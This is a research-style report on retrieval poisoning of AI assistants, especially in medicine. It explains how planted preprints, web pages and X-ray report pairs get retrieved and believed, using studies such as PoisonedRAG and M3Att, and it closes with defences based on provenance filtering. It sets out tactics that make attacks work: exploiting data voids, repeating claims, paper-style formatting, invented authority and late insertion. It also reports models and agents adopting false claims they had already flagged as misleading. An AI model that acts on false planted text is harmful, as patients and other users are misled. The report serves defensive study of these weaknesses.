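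The second preprint states that an institutional review board approved the trial and that every participant gave informed consent. Both statements are false, and the participants were invented. The statements fit the joke, but they are also uncomfortable because screeners at a preprint server look for statements like these.

The strongest objection is that the preprints may have been unnecessary. If the 13 April answers came from the blog posts, the team already had evidence, before submitting anything to Preprints.org, that a planted text could reach an assistant. The preprints added the finding about human researchers, but if the team had withdrawn them that summer, the dermatologists might never have come across them.

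A future study could avoid most of this. The researchers could put the texts on a website they control, set a date for taking them down, search regularly for citations, and write at once to anyone who cites them. They could choose a subject on which a wrong answer can't delay treatment, such as the history of an invented surgical instrument. Warning a preprint server in advance would spoil a test of its screening, but a study that only tests what AI assistants will repeat doesn't need a preprint server.

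## How easily does a planted document get retrieved?

In April 2024, a search for bixonimania could only have found texts by the team that invented it. A false claim about a real disease has to compete with legitimate documents to be among the few passages that reach the model.

### The score to beat

A text's embedding is the vector that represents it. It works a bit like a position on a map, with texts about blood pressure drugs near each other and texts about broken wrists somewhere else. The retriever passes on the k passages nearest to the question, where k is a fixed number.

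Suppose someone adds one planted document to the corpus. It reaches the model only if it is more similar to the question than the honest document that would otherwise take the last place:

similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, hₖ)

Here q is the question, p is the planted document and hₖ is the honest document with the k-th highest score. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues call the requirement that p rank in the top k the "retrieval condition".

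The table gives invented scores for two questions when k is five. The first is whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, and the second is whether a newly launched herbal extract is safe for the liver.

| Honest document | Ibuprofen with lisinopril | New herbal extract |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Fifth | 0.77 | 0.38 |

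If the model receives only the five highest-scoring pages and the fifth scores 0.77, a planted page about ibuprofen that scores 0.74 never reaches it. If the attacker rewrites the planted page and raises its score to 0.80, it ranks fourth and the page that scored 0.77 drops out. The model then receives one false page and four genuine ones.

The extract is close to a data void. None of the honest documents mentions it, and they score as high as they do only because they discuss other herbal products or liver damage in general. A planted page that scores 0.74 ranks first by a wide margin, and even a careless one that scores 0.40 is retrieved. A developer could set a minimum score, but that would remove the weak honest documents before it removed the planted page.

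Getting several planted documents retrieved is harder on a crowded topic. An attacker can take three of the five places only if their third-best document outscores the third-best honest one, which scores 0.81 for ibuprofen but only 0.44 for the extract. To take all five places, the attacker needs five planted documents that each outscore the best honest one.

### Two tests from 2024

*PoisonedRAG* tested how easily planted texts get retrieved for general-knowledge questions. Zou's team used two collections of Wikipedia passages, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and one of 8.8 million texts from the web. They picked 100 factual questions for each collection, chose a wrong answer to each, and inserted five short false texts per question directly into the database. Contriever, a general-purpose retrieval model, returned five texts for each question (k = 5). In the main test, the attacker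 couldn't inspect or query the retriever or the language model, but knew the exact questions and tailored the texts to them.

When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on one Wikipedia collection, 99% on the other, and 91% on the web collection. The planted texts filled between 89% and 100% of the available retrieval slots. Giving the attacker access to the retriever's internals made little difference.

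Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to someone who can only publish. The team inserted false texts that supported the wrong answer but left out the part meant to help retrieval. These texts took 48% of the places in the retrieved results for the smaller Wikipedia collection, 99% for the larger one and 36% for the web collection, with attack success rates of 69%, 100% and 57%. Ordinary false articles can therefore succeed without technical tricks, at least when there are five of them and no search engine or editor filters them out. Even these texts were probably better targeted than most web pages, since the team had written each one for a single known question.

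The team also repeated the main attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times as many as in the original test, and between 94% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the extra passages are about other subjects, so they score too low to displace the five false texts. Protection depends on how many good passages the corpus contains about the question being asked.

Zou's team suggests that an attacker could reach a corpus like this by editing Wikipedia, and cites an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. They didn't edit any pages themselves. Other editors might undo a real edit before somebody copied the page into the corpus.

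The other early test, *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), attacked a different kind of system, a knowledge graph, which is a database of links between things such as drugs, diseases and genes. Software had extracted the links from 3,818,528 medical papers. Researchers can use such a graph to rank drugs by how relevant they seem to a disease. The team's program, Scorpius, wrote one false abstract for each drug-disease pair it was told to connect, which the team mixed in with the real ones.

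One planted abstract was enough to move 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. A strict filter for suspicious links reduced the effect. Promoting one drug for every disease at once was much harder.

Scorpius doesn't show that a chatbot would retrieve a false abstract, because building a knowledge graph doesn't involve matching papers to a question and keeping the top five. The software reads every paper in the collection, so an attacker only has to get a paper included. The team had preprint servers in mind because existing tools already build knowledge graphs from preprints. They used a realistically large corpus but added the false abstracts directly, without testing whether one would pass a server's screening.

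Some of the comparisons seem relevant to retrieval. Yang and colleagues found that rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote, which fits the idea of a data void. Larger and more varied graphs were less vulnerable. A graph built from bioRxiv preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. The team attributes this to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers, but the two sets may also cover different subjects.

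### Medical questions

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on medical text in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used three corpora: about 126,000 passages from medical textbooks, 301,000 from the clinical reference StatPearls, and 2 million PubMed abstracts. They combined these with three retrievers, five sets of medical questions and five kinds of planted content, for a total of 225 combinations.

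The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the questions, can query the retriever and can add documents to the corpus. For each question, they inserted a tailored document and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top two results. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. MedCPT, a retriever built for biomedical searches, was not clearly safer than the general-purpose Contriever.

Much of the planted content had nothing to do with medicine, such as an invented student's phone number and a false claim about what Dutch people wear on a national holiday. It was still retrieved because a retriever gives the whole passage a single score. Xian's team found that if part of a passage closely matches the question, adding unrelated material shifts the passage's embedding mostly at right angles to the question's, so their similarity barely changes.

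The genuine textbook passages were also far from the questions. With Contriever, the average angle between a question and its five best passages was about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.34. With MedCPT, the average was between 41 and 53 degrees. This is probably because textbooks explain subjects in their own order and don't repeat the questions people ask. A text written to answer one question therefore has an advantage over a better source that covers the same point in passing, and the score it has to beat can be low even on a subject that textbooks cover well.

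The success rate depended a lot on the type of question. It was at least 95% in every test on MedQA, a set of long exam questions that describe a patient's history and test results. On BioASQ, whose questions average 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), it was around 60% with Contriever but much higher with the other two retrievers. The team suspects that planted documents are easier to retrieve for longer questions. It gives PubMedQA as an example, but those questions average just 24 tokens by the team's own count, so MedQA would have been a better example. If the team is right about length, the short questions that patients usually type may be somewhat harder to attack than the exam questions.

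There are two reasons to be careful with the PubMed results. First, because of limited computing power, the team used a random sample of 2 million from 23.9 million abstracts, so a planted document competed with only about one in 12 of the genuine abstracts on any subject. Second, the reported rates for PubMed and StatPearls are identical to two decimal places in more than half of the combinations, which is odd for two such different corpora, and the paper doesn't explain it.

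Xian and colleagues argue that their attack is feasible because PubMed is publicly accessible, but public access only lets people read it. To add a paper, an attacker would have to get it into a journal or archive that PubMed covers. The assistant's retriever would then still have to favour that paper's abstract over the full set of competitors. The study tests only retrieval and doesn't report what a model would have answered.

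### Databases of medical images

Some medical systems retrieve images along with text. A doctor submits a chest X-ray, the retriever finds similar X-rays with their written reports, and a model uses them to interpret the new image.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, attacked a medical AI system with false pairs of X-rays and reports. Their framework, MedThreatRAG, assumes a "semi-open" database that accepts regular updates from users or automated feeds. For retrieval, they used CLIP and OpenCLIP, which can compare images with text. They tested the attack on two collections of chest X-rays at poisoning rates of 15% and 35%.

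On the smaller collection, retrieval from clean data raised the F1 score of the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5 from 58 to 79. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds.) At the 15% rate, a mix of false images and reports cut the score to 59, which removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval. At 35%, the score fell to 51, lower than with no retrieval. False reports alone did more damage than false images alone.

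These poisoning rates are far beyond what a publisher could achieve, since a third of PubMed would be about 8 million abstracts. The paper's conclusion mentions the danger of "even a single adversarial knowledge injection", but the experiments don't test one. An employee or a compromised data feed could perhaps poison 15% of a small hospital database, so the result is more useful as a warning to hospitals about who can write to their systems.

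*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes M3Att, an attack that requires much less knowledge. The attacker doesn't know users' questions but has a sample of the database, which the researchers say an attacker could collect by using the system. They planted 40 image–report pairs in each of five collections, less than 1% of the data in each, and tested several image retrievers.

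The attack works because medical images look alike. Chest X-rays show much the same anatomy, so their embeddings form dense clusters, and an image near the center of a cluster is close to many of the X-rays that doctors might submit. The team made tiny changes to its planted images to move their embeddings closer to these centers. In one example, this raised the share of queries that returned a planted image in the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

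In M3Att, performance fell by an average of 8.78% across the tasks and models. This figure is not directly comparable with the 97% in *PoisonedRAG*, because it includes all the questions for which the retriever returned nothing false. When GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about one set of X-rays, for example, accuracy fell from 73% to between 63% and 67%, on a scale where guessing scores zero. On just the questions for which the retriever had picked a planted pair, accuracy was 50%. Failure to retrieve planted material therefore did much to limit the attack. Planting more made retrieval more likely, and when planted material made up about 8% of the data, the retriever picked some of it for nearly every query.

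M3Att shows that an attacker doesn't have to know the questions in advance. It is weaker evidence about preprints and web pages, because its retriever compared images with images and the team put the pairs directly into the database. If such a database collects figures from journals, an outsider might get an X-ray into it by publishing a case report, but nobody has tested this.

### What happens when honest texts compete

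Most of these experiments used one fixed corpus, so they don't show how much protection a well-covered topic gets. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by running 13 attacks under the same conditions. They used five sets of general questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and Contriever retrieving five texts per question (k = 5). They then repeated the test with five correct texts added for every targeted question, and again with 30.

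The table shows attack success rates for *PoisonedRAG* and for CorruptRAG-AK, a later attack in which each planted text is meant to succeed on its own.

| Question set | *PoisonedRAG*, original corpus | With 5 correct texts added | With 30 added | CorruptRAG-AK, original corpus | With 5 correct texts added | With 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
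| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

For Natural Questions, the second round added 500 texts to a corpus of 2,681,468, an increase of about 0.02%. This cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate from 62% to 11%. Zou's team had made the corpus nearly eight times larger without weakening the attack. The two results are strong evidence that the number of genuine texts close to the question matters much more than the size of the corpus. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most of the targeted questions had only one correct text in the top five, so the planted texts had little competition.

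The added texts were unusually strong competitors, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the right answer, and the team tailored them to the questions in much the same way as the planted ones. With five of each competing for five places, the planted texts took about half, as expected if both kinds were equally likely to be retrieved. A real clinical guideline doesn't repeat the patient's question, and Xian's team found that real medical passages can score quite low. Five ordinary honest documents would therefore probably keep out fewer planted texts than these five did. But a common medical question may have hundreds of relevant documents.

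In the benchmark, *PoisonedRAG* had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original paper. Planted texts again made up 96% of those retrieved, so retrieval doesn't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the difference came from which model wrote the false texts. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose to 84%.

Other attacks were more fragile. Phantom, which is meant to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen word, had a 0% success rate on Natural Questions when the retriever used its default measure of similarity, cosine similarity. The rate rose to 97% with the dot product, which also gives higher scores to embeddings with larger values and so gives an attacker more to exploit. Someone who plants a document usually can't find out which measure an assistant uses, so an attack that depends on one of them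 isn't very reliable.

Retrieving more passages helps only when there are good documents further down the list. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most attacks still worked when k, the number of passages retrieved, rose from five to 30, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. After the team added correct texts, a larger k brought in more planted texts along with the correct ones, but most attacks did not become more successful.

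### Exact wording and search engines

Nearly all of these attacks target the exact words of a question, which a real publisher wouldn't know. Two teams tested how much this matters by writing the planted texts first and then having GPT-4 rephrase the questions. In *PoisonedRAG*, success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on the web collection. Xian and colleagues describe a "slight decrease", which is fair for long exam questions, but on one set of shorter questions, MedCPT's retrieval of one kind of planted content fell from 81% to 52%. They also had GPT-4 make up 100 questions that doctors might ask and planted a document for each. The retriever found about 92% of these documents.

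An assistant may change a question more than a paraphrase does. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that rewrites the user's last message using the whole conversation. The attacks became less effective because the new query matched the planted texts less closely. They also found that systems that skip retrieval when the model is confident were harder to attack. Neither design helps much in a data void, where the planted text needs only a loose match and the model has little reason to be confident.

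The largest gap between these experiments and a real attack is that every team inserted its texts directly. The results may carry over fairly well to a research assistant with its own index of papers, once a planted paper is in the index. Many such tools search by similarity of meaning, although developers can add other signals, such as study type.

For an assistant that searches the live web, a search engine usually chooses the pages first. The chance of retrieval then has two parts:

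p(retrieved) = p(search engine returns the page) × p(passage selected from the results)

The laboratory rates are evidence about the second part at most, the chance that a page is selected once the search engine returns it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planted page about ibuprofen has a 90% chance of selection once returned, but the search engine returns it for only 2% of questions. The overall chance is 1.8%. A page about the herbal extract with the same chance of selection might be returned for 80% of questions, which would make the overall chance 72%. Neither the five attack studies nor the benchmark measured how often a search engine returns a planted page.

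The limited evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The maker of the fictional Apollo-9 wristband used more articles and more time to get it recommended among real products than to get it described by name. Google's AI Overviews often cite pages that rank poorly for the user's own words, but a planted page would probably still have to rank well in one of the searches that Google's model writes.

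## Does the model believe a planted document once it has read it?

When the retriever selects a planted page, the page is added to the model's prompt. The model may then ignore the page, mention it but contradict it, or repeat its claim as fact. The outcome depends on how the model handles a conflict between the page and what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge.

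Neither should always win. A model that always stuck to its training would make searching pointless, and one that always followed the text would let anyone with a retrieved page dictate the answer. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a text should move a careful reader:

odds(claim | text) = odds(claim) × P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false)

The model's odds before reading come from its training. The fraction is the probability that people would publish such a text if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would if it were false.

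Suppose a page claims that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and that from its training the model puts the odds of this at 1 to 50 (all numbers here are invented). If people are three times as likely to publish such a page when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 3 to 50, or about 6%. If the model starts with even odds for a newly launched herbal extract, a similar page about the extract raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent page would raise them to 9 to 1, but a copy of the first should add almost nothing. A seller would praise the extract whether or not it was safe, so a page known to be the seller's shouldn't change the odds.

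Language models don't do this calculation, but it is a useful standard for judging them, and experiments show that they often fall well short of it.

### One document and one health question

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on health questions. The team gave the models documents directly instead of having them retrieved. The questions came from two collections built for TREC, a series of search-technology evaluations. The 2020 collection is about COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 one covers other remedies, such as zinc in pregnancy and duct tape for warts. Human assessors had marked real web documents as helpful or harmful, depending on whether the documents agreed with the medical consensus. The team kept the questions that had at least one document of each kind, which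 left 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other topics.

The team also used six kinds of false text that a language model had written for an earlier study. Two kinds reworked an existing harmful document, one reversed the facts in a helpful document, and two imitated examples of harmful documents. For the sixth kind, "Liar", the model wrote a document from scratch to support the wrong answer.

Six models then answered each question with no document or with one document, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the correct position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions.

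| Model | Other topics: no document | Helpful | Harmful | Liar | COVID-19: no document | Helpful | Harmful | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 66.2 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 1.3 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 23.3 |
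| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 63.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 57.9 | 19.2 |

On topics other than COVID-19, reading one harmful page written by a human cut GPT-4.1's score from 88.9% to 37.7%, and every model answered fewer than 5% of questions correctly after reading a Liar document. The models had answered most of these questions correctly without any documents, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

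The reworked documents misled GPT-4.1 less often than the originals did, and it still answered 61–63% of questions correctly after reading them. The team suggests that the reworked documents seemed less natural because they inherited the limitations of the harmful pages, but this doesn't explain why the harmful pages themselves misled the model more often. Perhaps the rewriting softened some of the claims.

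All six models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 much better. The team suspects that developers trained them harder against pandemic misinformation. Sheer familiarity could have the same effect, since a model would have met a great many articles debunking COVID-19 cures and very few about duct tape. Knowing the right answer clearly isn't enough. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the other topics when it had no document, yet it gave way far more often when it had a harmful one. (These baselines are rough, because one question is worth about four percentage points.)

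Differences between the documents may also explain the gap. The COVID-19 pages came from a news archive and the others from a general web crawl, so the others could have been more persuasive. But the gap also appears with Liar documents, which came from neither source. An attacker would therefore do better to promote a remedy that nobody has debunked.

### Adding true documents

The team ran its remaining tests on GPT-4.1 alone. In one, the model read a helpful document together with a false "Liar" document. On general topics, with the question worded in favour of the right answer, a Liar document by itself left only 1.7% of answers correct. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. Both scores were still far below the 92.5% the model achieved on the same questions with no documents.

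Larger majorities had more effect. GPT-4.1 was right nearly every time when eight of ten passages were helpful. When eight were false, it got 4% of the general questions right with Liar passages and 26% with passages whose facts had been reversed, even though the questions leaned towards the right answer. It again did better on COVID-19 questions, getting 25% right with Liar passages and 94% with one kind of reworked text. The majority also came first in each list, but order had made little difference with two documents, so the size of the majority probably explains most of the result.

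In a third test, a ranking model chose the ten best passages from everything available, and more than nine of the ten were false texts written by a language model. GPT-4.1's score on neutral questions dropped to 13% for general topics and 25% for COVID-19. The test is less realistic than it looks, because the collection contained six such texts for every helpful document. On general topics, an attacker would have needed about 50 documents per question to compete with eight or nine helpful ones. The percentages in these ten-passage tests are also consistent with totals of only 23 general questions and 16 on COVID-19, so a single answer would move a score by four to six points.

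### How the user asks

Amirshahi and colleagues worded each question in three ways. For a treatment that doesn't work, for example, one user asks neutrally whether it works. A second has heard that it works but doesn't believe it, which hints at the right answer. A third says a doctor recommended it and asks how it works, which assumes the wrong answer.

With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the general questions correctly when the user's wording leaned towards the correct answer, 89% when it was neutral and 67% when it leaned towards a wrong answer. With a harmful page, the figures were 51%, 38% and 33%. Nearly all answers based on a Liar document were wrong, however the user worded the question.

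The team reports the same order across models and datasets, but its tables contain exceptions. For example, when given a helpful document about COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 95.8% of the time if the user leaned toward the wrong answer and 86.0% of the time if the user leaned toward the right one.

Still, the usual pattern helps supplement sellers. Someone who has seen an advertisement for a supplement is likely to ask how it works rather than whether it works, and the planted page then confirms the assumption that it works.

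### Clinical notes and Reddit posts

The style of a false text may also matter. Mahmud Omar and colleagues studied 20 language models in a paper published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They took real hospital discharge notes and had physicians insert one false recommendation into each, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. They also used 140 health myths from online forums and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written or checked.

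Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge note, but only 8.9% when it came from Reddit. Reuters gives an overall rate of about 32% in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The study involved more than 3.4 million queries, although Mount Sinai, which led the study, counts nine models and more than a million prompts in its statement *Can Medical AI Lie?*

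Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because the claims also differed. The Reddit myths were common rumours, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included rebuttals of many of them. The physicians made up the advice in the discharge notes. *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a trade-press summary, reports that the models accepted few of the false claims in the physicians' short scenarios, which fits poorly with Klang's explanation because these were clinical too. The models may have accepted more from the discharge notes because one false line is harder to detect in a long, otherwise accurate note.

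The team also framed the claims with ten kinds of bad argument. Telling a model that many people supported a claim made the model almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it. Models were more likely to accept a claim when told that a senior clinician endorsed it or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. An attacker could easily claim similar authority by putting an invented professor's name on a preprint.

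Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. The medical model MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

None of these tests involved retrieval, and the basic prompt asked the models to look for false information. An assistant answering a patient doesn't usually get that instruction, so it could be easier to fool. But it might also have other documents to compare with the planted one.

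*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about style because it kept the false conclusion the same and changed only its presentation. AI research agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of their reports when it was presented as a research paper, 53.0% as a blog post, 44.0% as a news article and 37.5% as a social media post. The tasks were general research rather than medical, but if the result carries over, a fake preprint has an advantage over a fake web page simply because it looks like a paper.

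### Knowing that a source is weak

A model could guard against planted documents by checking where a claim comes from. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models do this. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and *The New York Times* to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned rants. Each document carried a web address or other label, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

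In the first task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, so the model should have declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 answered anyway at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with failure rates from 37% when the source was 4chan to 71% when it was fan fiction.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o3 failed at most 8% of the time in 11 of the 12 pairings and 28% of the time in the other. The older Llama 3.3 70B had failure rates from 18% to 46%.

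In the third task, models wrote a summary from two documents that contained different facts but didn't contradict each other. The unreliable document's fact appeared in 41–87% of o3's summaries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary of a government agency.

Models therefore seem to become careful when other information contradicts a document. Other information will usually contradict a planted page that attacks a well-known treatment, but it may not contradict one that claims a new use for an obscure supplement.

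The gap between recognising a weak source and discounting it also appears in newer models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four. The researchers asked models which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which of the two claims, A or B, the evidence supported, then swapped the records and asked again:

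effect of record = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source does

An effect of 100 percentage points means the model always switched to the source with the better record, and 0 means the records made no difference. The table's last column shows how much the answers changed when reports came from independent observations instead of one shared observation.

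| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of record | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B made little or no use of that information. These effects don't measure accuracy, because the scenarios have no single right answer, and switching every time may be an overreaction when one source has only a somewhat better record. The effects also depend on the set-up. In a different comparison, independent evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

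Instructions that restated the facts about each source and added a rule for weighing them raised the effect of the record from under 5 points to about 65 in two other Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The same instructions had little effect on a smaller Qwen model.

### Copies and impossible statistics

When models do take sources into account, they rank them fairly sensibly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least.

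Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models switched from a government agency's claim to the user's. Repetition shifted the answers by about 30 percentage points on average. The effect was similar, at 34 points, when two different users made the claim in separate tables. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still chose the government agency's claim. Repeating the words seems to matter much more than the number of people who agree.

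Giving a claim more weight just because it is repeated is a mistake under Bayes' rule, and generative engine optimization (GEO) firms already exploit it by spreading near-identical articles across many sites. Asking the models to ignore repetition wasn't enough to remove the bias, but further training of one small model removed nearly four-fifths of it.

Statistics can also give a weak source too much influence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a number. One of the three topics was how common a disease is. The researchers varied how one source presented its figure and measured how far it pulled the model's estimate:

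pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed this one. Describing a plausible method raised the pull a lot, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Adding impossible statistics instead, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample, produced a further increase about 74% as large. Jargon from the wrong field had hardly any effect.

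Most of the models could spot the impossible numbers when they reviewed the claim by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in the disease example 96% of the time. In the discussion, it questioned the same flaw in under 2% of cases, and usually relied on the source anyway. A model might therefore catch errors like those in the bixonimania abstracts if someone asked it to review the abstract, but miss them when the abstract is one of several search results.

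Pradhan and Goley found that prompting models to check statistics also made them more sceptical of valid numbers. They call this "blanket skepticism", a term that seems too strong for some cases. When they told Opus 4.5 to check that each source's numbers were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. A vaguer instruction to think critically did not help.

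According to these four studies of how models weigh sources, a model's ability to judge a source when asked is a poor guide to how it will use that source in an answer. None of them tested a preprint or a predatory journal against a clinical guideline. The ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* suggests that a health ministry's guideline would have an advantage, but that study compared fictional agencies with newspapers and strangers on social media. A preprint has a research paper's format and statistics, and both seem to make a claim more persuasive.

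### Agents that keep searching

Most of the models discussed so far read a fixed set of documents once. A deep research agent plans an investigation, searches many times, takes notes and writes a long report, so it might discover that a planted claim is false.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 100 research tasks. For each one, a model devised a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. The team kept a document only if five models with web search, including the one that wrote it, all classed it as misleading. After manual screening, 5,933 documents remained. The team added some of these to the agents' search results without publishing anything online. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or rebutted it.

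The two open-source agents, each running on three different models, never reached the false conclusions when there were no planted documents. With one planted document, they reached them 54.7% of the time on average. The average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. A document's place in the search results made almost no difference.

The small effect of extra documents seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition in *Whose Facts Win?* The most likely explanation is that repetition makes a model favor one claim over a competing one, and many of these claims may have had no competitor. Some of the false conclusions relied on made-up methods or events, so a search for contrary evidence might have found nothing. The tasks weren't medical, so 54.7% isn't the chance that an agent would believe a false page about ibuprofen.

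All three models that powered the agents were among the five that had classed every document as misleading. They recognised a false document when that was their only task, but relied on it when writing a report.

The timing of the planted material mattered most. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the material was present from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. Agents therefore probably correct some errors if they keep working after reading a false document, although the late documents may also have had more influence because the agents read them last.

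The correction is unreliable, and agents can also compound an error. In some runs, an agent saved a false claim in its notes early on and reused it when writing the report. The team also tried adding a second agent to check each claim in the finished report, but this agent searched the same poisoned results. Combining this check with a prompt to verify evidence cut the rate to as little as 15% with one model. With another model, the rate was 62%, higher than with either measure alone.

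Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after reading one document and 54% after reading three. The rate was only 8% for documents attributed to obscure, low-authority institutions. However, the team had to supply the documents as users' own files, and an agent might reasonably give more weight to those than to a random website.

*SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents by inserting one unreliable website into their results. Its 300 cases covered five kinds of risk, including misinformation and prompt injection. The agents were highly vulnerable, and reminding them that sources might be unreliable gave only limited protection. Some of the websites contained hidden commands, so the overall result doesn't measure only how often agents believe false claims.

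### Are newer models harder to fool?

Newer models are harder to fool, but only in some ways. GPT-5 resisted harmful COVID-19 pages better than GPT-4.1 but did no better against Liar documents on other topics. In the SMeL Test, models that reason before answering were much better at choosing between contradictory sources, but o3 still failed almost every time when the bad source was the only one.

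In the two agent systems, the strongest of the three models did worst in one and came second in the other. GPT-5.4 detected the impossible disease statistic in 20% of reviews, while Qwen 32B, a small open model, detected it in 93%.

The most encouraging result in the study by Zhang and colleagues is that the effect of a source's record of accuracy rose from 6.3 points with GPT-5.4 to 100 with GPT-6 Sol. But every prompt in that study included this record. An assistant that finds a new preprint by an unknown author has no such record unless someone builds a system to supply it.

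## Can filtering by source keep planted documents out?

Some models can distinguish good sources from bad ones but still give both the same weight. Developers can filter documents by provenance instead of relying on the model's judgement. Provenance here means a document's recorded author, publisher, type, review status and later corrections.

### Where a filter can act

| Filter | Stage | What happens to a planted document |
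|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Before indexing | It stays out unless its source is on the list |
| Blocklist | Before indexing | It gets in unless its source is on the list |
| Reweighting | Ranking | It stays in the corpus but needs a closer match to the question |
| Label | Writing the answer | The model reads it together with a note about its origin |
| Audit | After retrieval | A further check can discard it or warn the user |

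An allowlist keeps out a new predatory journal until somebody adds it, while a blocklist lets it in until somebody notices it. New journals and websites are cheap to set up, so an attacker can escape a blocklist by changing names. UpToDate Expert AI in effect has an allowlist with one entry, which is very hard to get past but excludes nearly all other sources.

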